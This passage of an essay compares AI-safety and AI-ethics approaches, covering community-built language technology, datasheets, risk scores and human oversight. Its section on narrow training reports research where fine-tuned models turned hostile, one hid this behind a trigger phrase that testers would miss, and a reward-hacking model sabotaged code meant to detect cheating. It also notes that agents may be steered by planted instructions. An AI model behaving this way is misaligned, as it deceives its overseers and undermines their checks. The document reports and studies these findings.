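Researchers have since reduced the fault. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched off small parts of a later version of the model one at a time to find which ones made it invent text in response to street noise. Three of the 20 parts they tested accounted for more than 75% of the inventions. Retraining those three removed over 80% of the inventions on recordings without speech, while the error rate on ordinary speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result shows how much easier a fault is to repair when researchers can state exactly what the output should have been, in this case no text. It does not establish that Whisper is safe for patients with aphasia, whose recordings mix speech with long pauses.

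### Narrow training with broad effects

The easiest way to restrict a general chatbot is to give it written instructions about its job. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site. Then all hell broke loose* (2023) describes a ChatGPT-based assistant that a Californian Chevrolet dealer put on its website. Visitors got it to write computer code, and one got it to agree to sell him a car for a dollar. The dealer intended the assistant for a particular task, but the underlying model could still do other tasks. Developers can add filters that reject unrelated requests, but then they have to test the filters too.

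Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of one task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that this can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

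On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some said AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment" because nothing in the fine-tuning examples mentioned humans, AI or power.

A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so training on a narrow task was not enough to produce it. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. It also gave almost no hostile answers. The apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

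In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers about half the time when the phrase appeared and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have passed the model.

Other researchers have found the effect with different tasks and much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o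 associated with the hostile answers, and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

These experiments used deliberately bad examples, which a careful developer would avoid. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour elsewhere got worse. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the spread to other behaviour by 75–90%, although the model continued to cheat.

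When a general model is scoped to one task, tests within that task may miss what training has changed. Testers who treated Betley's model as a programming assistant could have found the insecure code, but they would have had no reason to ask about the future of humanity. The model's opinions on that subject might never matter in a product that accepted only programming requests, but they could matter a great deal if a customer connected the same model to email and a web browser.

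The model that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code behaved well, but it was still a general model that could discuss leases or give medical advice. Restricting it to programming would take extra software, and someone would have to check that users could not bypass that software. A developer who trains a small system from scratch on material chosen for one job, as some organisations do for Māori and Ethiopian languages, has far fewer unwanted abilities to restrict.

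## Curated data and systems built for particular users

A system can have a well-defined task and still fall short of what AI-ethics authors want. Meta's No Language Left Behind, released in 2022, only translates text, and bilingual readers can check its output. Gebru nevertheless uses it as an example of what is wrong with the industry, because one company built a single model for about 200 languages and is not accountable to their speakers.

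In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, a book extract on Literary Hub, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that applications of machine learning deserve a place among everyday tools if they are "well scoped, well tested, and involve appropriate training data". Their examples are spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists which parts of a scan need the most scrutiny. Training data can be inappropriate because it does not resemble what the system's users will say or write. The ethics authors also consider it inappropriate if a company took it without asking.

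### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru worked on documenting data several years before she criticised AGI. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), she and six colleagues pointed out that every electronic component comes with a sheet stating its operating characteristics and recommended uses, while machine-learning datasets had no equivalent. They wrote questions for a dataset's creators to answer, covering why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who will maintain it. If the data concern people, the creators also state whether those people knew about the collection and consented to it. Gebru and her colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped writing them would make the creators think.

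If a radio station recorded an elderly woman reading phrases in Māori, a datasheet for the recordings would state who invited her, which region's dialect she spoke and what she agreed to. A developer who later wanted to make a synthetic voice from the recordings could see that she had agreed only to help a computer transcribe speech.

A model card does the same for a trained model. Mitchell, Wu, Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers list the main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses under "intended use", and report test results separately for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card suggests light-hearted uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs recorded only how faces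 looked. The results show that when the program said someone was smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups.

These documents disclose a developer's choices but do not limit them. A developer could list "everyone" as the intended users and still complete the card. Buyers can also ignore the card. In its model card for Whisper, OpenAI advised against using the model in settings where errors could have serious consequences, but companies built products for doctors on it anyway. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers usually described how they had trained a model but often skipped its limitations and evaluation.

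### The argument in "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, argues that a larger dataset does not necessarily represent more kinds of people, because the people who write the most online are not a fair sample of humanity. For example, OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that users had posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment also drives some people off popular sites, so text collected from those sites includes less of their writing.

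Automatic cleaning can make this worse. One widely used collection of web pages excluded any page that contained one of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues warned that this would also remove pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Dodge and colleagues tested the filter later that year, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, and found that it had removed 42% of documents that a classifier identified as African American English, but about 6% of those identified as white American English.

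Bender, Gebru and their colleagues recommended that developers set a budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document within it. A company that took this literally could not have trained GPT-4. The filtered collection that Dodge and colleagues studied contains about 365 million documents, and spending one minute on each would take a person about 3,000 years of full-time work. Developers could document the collection as a whole much faster by recording its sources and checking samples, but they still would not know what most of it contained.

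Small datasets can also misrepresent people, especially if the few who compile them have similar backgrounds. Curation helps when the curators know the users well enough to notice what is missing. Gebru's best examples are therefore organisations whose members work on their own languages.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five Māori tribes. It began broadcasting around 1990 and kept its recordings, including some of native Māori speakers born in the late nineteenth century. In 2013 the community's elders agreed that the station should put the recordings online. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so the station decided to build a speech recogniser.

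Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud, then ran a public campaign. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to Lee's article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, or about seven minutes per person. Mahelona and Jones (2020) say in *Indigenous ASR* that these recordings enabled Te Hiku to build the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori.

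The contributors gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku may use the data only for the benefit of the Māori people, and it describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. In the AI Now Institute interview, Gebru says Te Hiku refused an American company's request to license the data. She says Te Hiku told the company that the company's people had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents and now wanted to sell it back as a service.

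*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Te Hiku staff, describes how the recogniser developed. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on test sentences that Te Hiku had chosen. Te Hiku also changed the type of neural network, so the extra data can't explain all of the improvement. Lee gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori with English. NZ Herald (2024) called the 92% figure the best in the world. These numbers come from Te Hiku or from NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, so an outside test would be more convincing.

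Te Hiku's account of a mistake supports Gebru's position better than its accuracy figures do. Its speech recogniser tended to lose text when the speaker changed, so engineers trained a new version that handled these changes better and had a lower word error rate. But when the station's language specialists read the transcripts, they found that the new version had become unreliable on a feature of the local dialect. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write it "wh". Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes turned "whakamua" ("forward") into the meaningless "haka mua".

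The specialists refused to release the recogniser. The team suspected that 930 hours of English recordings, added so that it could handle both languages, had trained it to write "h" wherever it detected the sound. The team then added about 90 hours from the public campaign, with many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The dialect problem was then mild enough for the specialists to approve the release, and the word error rate fell further.

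An engineer who looked only at the average would have released a recogniser that was worse for the people who own the station. A large company could also hire specialists in the dialect, but it would have less reason to let them stop a release over one tribe's pronunciation. Not all of Te Hiku's data are recordings that people volunteered. For Te Hiku, curation means that someone who knows the language judges what to add, including synthetic speech.

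### Lesan and translation for Ethiopia

Lesan translates between English and two languages spoken in Ethiopia, Amharic and Tigrinya. Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021), in *Lesan*, describe how they gathered text for it. Media companies, libraries and archives supplied books and magazines, many only on paper, so the team built software to read the Ethiopic script and corrected its errors by hand. They also collected text from news sites, blogs, and religious and legal websites. Another program then matched sentences with their translations. The paper does not give the size of the collection.

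The team asked expert evaluators to choose 20 short news stories and score each translation from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent). The evaluators did not know which system had produced each translation. The table shows the average scores for whole stories and the best-scoring commercial system in each direction. Google did not yet offer Tigrinya translation.

| Direction | Lesan | Best rival |
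|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.71 | 2.54 (Google) |
| English to Amharic | 3.17 | 2.88 (Google) |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.86 | 1.85 (Microsoft) |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.77 | 1.44 (Microsoft) |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.19 | 2.17 (Microsoft) |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.63 | 1.89 (Microsoft) |

Hadgu and colleagues conclude that Lesan was better in all six translation directions, but two of its leads are negligible. Its lead for English to Tigrinya was 0.02, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If that describes the variation among 20 stories, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 / √20, or 0.13. The lead of 0.74 for Tigrinya to English is large enough to take seriously, and translation in that direction would help outsiders read what people in Tigray wrote about the war of 2020 to 2022.

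Two years later, Abdelkadir, Abadi and Hadgu (2023), in *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, examined how Google, Microsoft and Lesan translated about 800 passages. They found quality problems in 61.2% of the translations, according to the study's poster, and mistranslations and omissions were the most common errors. That figure combines the three systems, so it does not show whether Lesan, which was built by people who know Tigrinya, was still ahead. A lack of data is part of the reason for the errors. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a research survey, reports that most translation studies used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs.

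Lesan seems to have changed the terms on which it gets its data since 2021. The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* says Lesan pays people in Tigray for their knowledge of different dialects and treats them as partners. Hadgu says this has produced colloquial and dialect text that nobody could find online. The foundation, which funds DAIR, repeats Lesan's claim to outperform Google and Microsoft but reports no new test of it.

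### Ghana NLP's volunteers

Ghana NLP builds translation and speech software for Ghanaian languages such as Twi and Ewe. Its founder, Paul Azunre, also runs Khaya.ai, a company that offers such tools to the public. Ghana NLP says more than 500 people volunteer on its projects. Azunre would prefer to pay them, but he says in Tech Labari's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages* that finding the money is his biggest difficulty, and that foreign companies and foundations are often surprised when he brings up payment.

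*English-Twi Parallel Corpus for Machine Translation* (Azunre et al., 2021) describes one of the group's datasets, which has 25,421 pairs of sentences in English and Akuapem Twi. A program produced the first drafts of the Twi sentences, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Volunteers wrote another 697 pairs, which the researchers considered better and reserved for testing. The group fine-tuned an existing translation model on the large set and tested it on the small one, so the accuracy figures again come from the developer.

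Azunre told the MacArthur Foundation that large companies generate data for African languages automatically, which they would not do for their own languages because it does not work as well. His group also used machine drafts for the Twi sentences, but native speakers read each one. The two approaches differ less than his remark suggests, but the human check is important because a model trained on its own unchecked errors will tend to repeat them.

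### A federation instead of a giant

Gebru says each of these organisations faces pressure to claim more than it can do. Potential customers tell a company that knows Ethiopia to come back when it covers more languages. After Meta announced No Language Left Behind, which includes 55 African languages, some potential investors told small language companies to close because "Facebook has solved it". She also says people at OpenAI and elsewhere have warned such companies that a larger model will soon put them out of business and that they would do better to supply data for very little money.

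Gebru heard these stories from the founders and does not name the investors or say how much money the companies lost. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, a 2023 paper by Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, similarly argues that Meta's claims diverted resources from local startups, but two of its authors founded such organisations. The account is plausible, since investors do avoid small companies that compete with free products from large ones. Losing investment this way would be unfair only if Meta's model was worse than its publicity implied, which is partly a question about accuracy.

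Gebru's answer is a federation whose members would share data but stay independent. A customer who wanted both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could buy them through one interface. DAIR is now setting this up under the name Huniki. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* shows the logos of Lesan, Ghana NLP, Khaya and the South African company Lelapa, among others. The federation would look to customers like one multilingual system but consist of separate models, each with its own task and experts. The arrangement resembles Aguirre's composite systems, which he intended as a way to keep such systems under control, but Gebru's purpose is to keep small companies in business.

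The federation plans to run on its own small data centre. DAIR estimates that a cluster bought for $400,000 would do work for which cloud companies charge almost $2 million a year. At those prices it would pay for itself in about ten weeks, but the comparison probably assumes that the machines are always busy. If DAIR and its partners needed them for only a tenth of the year, renting the same capacity would cost about $200,000 a year, and the cluster would take two years to pay for itself, even before electricity, repairs and staff. Sharing the cluster among several organisations therefore spreads the cost and also keeps the machines in use.

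### Are specialists more accurate?

Large companies are still improving their own models for these languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a family of speech recognisers covering more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no recogniser had supported before. Meta reported that the largest version had a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the languages covered, but in only 36% of those with less than ten hours of labelled speech.

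The character error rate counts wrong letters and spaces instead of wrong words, so Meta's 10% is not comparable with Te Hiku's. *Nufo* (2026), a benchmark for speech recognition in Ewe, includes a seven-word sentence in which Whisper joined the words "mega" and "foni". This slip counts as two word errors out of seven (29%), because one word is wrong and another is missing, but only one character error out of 28 (under 4%). A reader would barely notice it, but a low character error rate can also hide dangerous mistakes, such as "can" for "can't" in a medical note.

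*Nufo* also compares the mistakes of Whisper and AfriHuBERT, a speech model adapted to African languages. In some of its examples, Whisper replaced a word with a real Ewe word that sounded similar, while AfriHuBERT spelled out a name roughly as it sounded. A journalist would probably spot a misspelled name more easily than a plausible wrong word. The researchers warn that these examples are only illustrations, and that they would need to count such errors over the whole test to show a pattern.

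An average error rate can hide poor performance in a minority language. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews that included English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. The best version had a word error rate of 12.1%, good enough for a first draft. But some versions did badly on the non-English parts, and Whisper invented words during a passage of Taishanese. A historian who saw only the 12.1% figure would not know to check those parts most carefully.

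General models have improved quickly at translation. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) rated translations of scientific texts in six African languages. In one set of ratings for Amharic, fluency rose from 1.3 for GPT-4o to 3.6 for GPT-5.4, and the figure for accuracy errors fell from 5.5 to 1.4. Lesan's 2021 comparison with Google is therefore weak evidence about which system an Amharic speaker should use now.

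*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compared several large companies' systems. Google's translation service did best for most languages, ahead of general chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude. This supports building a system for one task, but Google's service covers more than a hundred languages and belongs to one of the world's largest companies. GPT-5.4 and Google's general model Gemini both translated Ethiopian Tigrinya into English better than Google's and Microsoft's translation services did. Lesan had its clearest lead in that direction in 2021. Some systems produced almost nothing usable when translating from English into certain languages, such as Dinka.

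Broader tests still find worse results for African languages. AfroBench, as summarised by Lelapa AI, tested language models on 15 tasks in 64 African languages and found a clear gap linked to how much text is available online. Lelapa is a federation member, but academic researchers built the benchmark. A specialised model might do better where a general model does poorly, but the general model's poor result doesn't prove that one does.

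Developers can also build a specialized system from a general model. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) describes fine-tuning a multilingual translation model for Tigrinya and changing how it splits words. The resulting model did much better than multilingual models without such training on a test covering religion, news, health and education. Its developers needed local knowledge and curated text, but they also relied on a large model that someone else had trained on data collected in bulk. Ghana NLP took a similar approach when it fine-tuned its Twi translator.

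To test Gebru's claim fairly, an outside laboratory would need to run Te Hiku's recogniser, Lesan and the latest large models on new recordings and texts, including dialects, and let speakers of the languages judge the results. None of the studies above does this. There is strong evidence that local knowledge helps catch errors that averages hide. The evidence that a small, separately trained model is more accurate than the best large one is mostly several years old or comes from the small model's developer, and the advantage may well have disappeared for written Amharic and Tigrinya.

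### Accuracy and control over data

Te Hiku would still have reasons to refuse a Māori speech recogniser from Meta even if it were more accurate. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the station's 2022 article on data sovereignty, notes that anyone who uploads recordings to Google's services gives Google the right to create new works from them. Google could, for example, train a speech model on recordings of tribal elders and charge the tribes to use it.

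Te Hiku made a similar complaint about Whisper in a 2023 essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. OpenAI had listed 1,381 hours of Māori speech in the model's training data. Te Hiku questioned where the recordings came from and who had the right to provide them, both of which a datasheet would have stated.

A licence that lets anyone use data does not solve the problem. Meta says it worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers for Omnilingual ASR, which meets one of Azunre's demands. It then released the recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them, including other companies. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) reports that speakers on a panel about African language data discussed the worry that open licences may let outsiders profit from a community's data and give nothing back.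 The Kaitiakitanga licence is one alternative, and Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default for Māori cultural content produced with a New Zealand government innovation lab. But under such a licence, researchers elsewhere need permission to test or improve the model, and a small group working on another language cannot simply reuse the recordings.

Control can also improve accuracy indirectly. Te Hiku credits its success in collecting recordings to the trust that Māori communities place in it, and Hadgu says people in Tigray are glad to help when they learn that the software will include their dialect. People who distrusted the developer might not have given the same recordings, even if paid. But the case for Te Hiku's licence does not depend on whether it lowered the word error rate.

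Who exercises control also matters. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes, and its elders helped set its purpose. Lesan is a company that pays some speakers of the language it translates, but millions of other Tigrinya speakers have no vote on what it does. Ghana NLP's volunteers are unpaid and have no obvious legal control over products that use their work. All three are closer to their users than Meta is, but the term "community-rooted" covers quite different arrangements.

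### Removing hazardous knowledge

AI-safety researchers also choose training data carefully, but mostly to keep a model from learning certain information. A general model trained on the whole web may learn information that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually train the model afterward to refuse requests for that information, but anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away, just as they could train away an oracle's passivity.

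In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning hazardous biology by filtering out documents on it before training. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and in the fuller version of the filter a small classifier then judged which of these to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, each with 6.9 billion parameters, using about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

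The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, which the researchers describe as more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training.

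In a separate experiment, researchers at Anthropic (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. They reported that this reduced the model's margin above chance on harmful questions by 33% in relative terms, with no significant loss of useful abilities. The result supports the general method, but it also shows that the model still learned much of the harmful knowledge.

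Filtering does not stop a model from using a document about a dangerous subject if a user pastes one into the conversation or connects the model to a search engine, as O'Brien and colleagues confirmed. The attack text was only about 0.05% as long as the original training text, so a determined attacker would probably have more trouble finding the right documents than paying for the computing. The models were also small by the standards of 2025, and a larger one might infer some of the removed material from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

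Safety filtering removes a subject from the training data and keeps nearly everything else. The finished model still has opinions and biases from the web, has no particular users, and may have learned from people who never agreed to it. If the filter misses a document, the model may learn something dangerous. Te Hiku's speech recogniser, by contrast, learns only from recordings and text that somebody chose to include. It has no knowledge of virology to remove, and it produces only transcripts. It does badly at things the staff overlook, such as long numbers, which were rare in the training data.

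The two methods also address different problems. A biology filter would not have detected that a speech recogniser had become less accurate on a northern accent. Even a perfect datasheet for a collection of virology papers, all used with their authors' consent, would not make a model trained on them safe to publish.

Aguirre's scheme has a gap, because a passive adviser could still contain too much knowledge about viruses. Developers could help address this by filtering that subject out of the training data for an otherwise general model. Filtering would suit Bengio's Scientist AI less well, since the Predictor needs broad data and must recognise the dangers it is meant to guard against. A Guardrail trained without any material on biological weapons might approve an answer that helped someone build one.

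## Human control over decisions and actions

Choosing a model's training data does not determine who acts on its output. Both the safety and the ethics proposals call for people to keep that power when the stakes are high. In the safety proposals, a person at the last step can stop the machine before it takes an irreversible action. The ethics proposals focus on whether that person notices ordinary mistakes, and who is blamed when nobody does.

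### The ethics case against full autonomy

An argument against autonomy as such has come from the ethics side. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program the AI model inside it controls. Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru and was the first author of the paper that proposed model cards. For an imaginary online shop, the five levels might look like this:

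| Level | What the model controls | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing that the program does next | drafts a reply for staff to read |
| Router | which of several fixed paths the program takes | sends a complaint to billing or to delivery |
| Tool call | which function runs, and with what inputs | picks the refund function and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | traces a parcel, orders a replacement and emails the customer |
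| Fully autonomous agent | new code, which it writes and runs | writes and runs a program that refunds everyone whose parcel is late |

Karnofsky's planner, whose last step is to report its answer, would be in the top row. In each row below that, the user and the developer have less control and the model has more.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people grows with this loss of control. Language models make mistakes at every level. A mistake in a draft reply matters only if somebody sends it, but a multi-step agent builds on its own mistakes. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one error. Security also becomes harder. At the first four levels, the developer decides what code the model can run and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around that block,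 perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions for it.

They examined 14 values, from accuracy to privacy, and found that some benefits grow with autonomy too. A more autonomous assistant needs less guidance and, if it is accurate, saves more time. But they see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That seems too strong, because an agent that can write new code can do jobs that nobody has written a function for. Their sources are product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and they did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. The levels also don't account for what a system can affect. A tool call that can refund any amount could cost the shop more than a multi-step agent with a €50 limit.

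It is unclear which products Mitchell and colleagues would forbid. Their table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include the coding agents that companies have sold since 2025. Their text calls systems "fully autonomous" only if they do this "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that works in a sealed-off part of a computer and asks before it runs each command would probably be allowed under the text's definition but forbidden if the table is applied.

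The argument comes close to the safety position. Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps which look safe one at a time could combine into a disaster, and compare this with the safety authors' worry that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. They also write that AGI, if developed, should not have full autonomy. Their historical example, which would also fit Aguirre's argument, is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

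But Mitchell and colleagues do not base their case on what an AI system might want. They doubt that AI agents have beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, and an agent with no goal of its own could still pass on confidential data because a stranger told it to. Bengio's remedy, a predictor with no goals, would therefore address only part of their concern. Their scale also does not measure intelligence or generality. Aguirre would accept a highly autonomous system if it were narrow enough, but Mitchell and colleagues object to an agent that writes and runs code without limits, however narrow its job is.

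Some AI-ethics researchers prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control. They say the safety of these systems depends partly on how people are involved. Hospitals and courts have years of experience with an extreme case, in which software only gives advice.

### Risk scores that only advise

A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen to a particular person. It meets Karnofsky's definition of a tool, since the program produces a number and a doctor or judge acts on it. Many AI-ethics authors consider such scores among the most harmful uses of AI.

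Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

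The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

The Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them, along with roughly 170 patients who did not have it. A nurse who sees seven false alarms for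 every real one may reasonably start to ignore all the alarms.

Epic disputed the result. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The seller and the hospital meant different things by "predict sepsis", even though it sounds like a well-defined task.

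The sepsis model also performed poorly at some hospitals outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model's usefulness therefore ranged from almost none to good depending on the hospital, and a doctor reading the score had no way to tell how well the model worked at their own.

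In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the old version at every site. False alarms were still a problem. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

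The improvement came with better engineering and local data, broadly in line with the AI-ethics proposals, though the researchers did not test whether the new model saves lives. They report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, so having a doctor make the decision had not been enough to get a poor model withdrawn.

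Judges also consult scores when they decide on bail. COMPAS, a commercial program, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years or fail to appear in court. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to all predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. COMPAS is one of their main examples. Both COMPAS and Google Maps, Karnofsky's usual example, are tools by his definition, but Google Maps is not predictive optimization because it predicts how long a route will take, not a person's future.

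From 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues compiled 47 examples and chose eight influential ones to study closely. They describe seven recurring flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every one of the eight. Several of these flaws would remain even if the prediction were accurate or the judge careful:

- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A forecast of rain is all anyone needs to decide about an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. Bail is different. A higher bail can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a judge who acts on the forecast may help to make it come true.
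- **The data may measure the wrong thing.** ImpactPro, a program for finding patients who need extra care, predicted how much each patient's care would cost. People who have trouble getting treatment cost less, however ill they are.
- **The training data may come from somewhere else.** The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial score, used cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. A score that meant a 20% risk in the training data might then mean about 2%, and judges would jail many people who posed little danger.

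The judge cannot see such faults from the score alone. They can occur even when the purpose is acceptable, such as getting help to the sickest patients.

Wang and colleagues want developers to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it, whereas at present critics have to show that it does harm. In their February 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they instead say that it fails on its own terms, meaning that it does not deliver the promised accuracy and fairness. They also admit that their category has unclear boundaries. Their criticism applies less strongly when a judge treats a score as one of several factors. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a large group that includes Wang and the same three colleagues, have since discussed the difference between predicting an outcome and intervening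 in it.

Judges and doctors may not do better alone, even when the scores are bad. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is often inconsistent and biased. Whether to use a score depends on what people do with it, which researchers have studied in some detail.

### How well people oversee machines

Many governments permit officials to use algorithms provided a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as European data protection law does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may use their own discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

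Green's main objection is that people are bad at this job. Many defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They follow advice that other evidence contradicts, or overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. When police in London tried out live face recognition, officers judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

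American judges often overrule algorithms' recommendations, but not in ways that reassure Green. Studies in several jurisdictions found that judges rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Green cites a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen reports of child neglect with the help of a score, overrode many of its errors, but considers it an exception.

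He also thinks oversight rules can make things worse by making a bad system acceptable. The company behind COMPAS acknowledged that the system makes mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's supreme court then allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing, on the grounds that they would use their discretion. If a score is wrong, the seller can blame the judge for trusting it.

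Green would make an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that its staff can actually oversee it, and get approval after public review before using it. This moves much of the human control to an earlier point, when people can still reject the whole system. He does not want to ban algorithms outright or remove people from the process.

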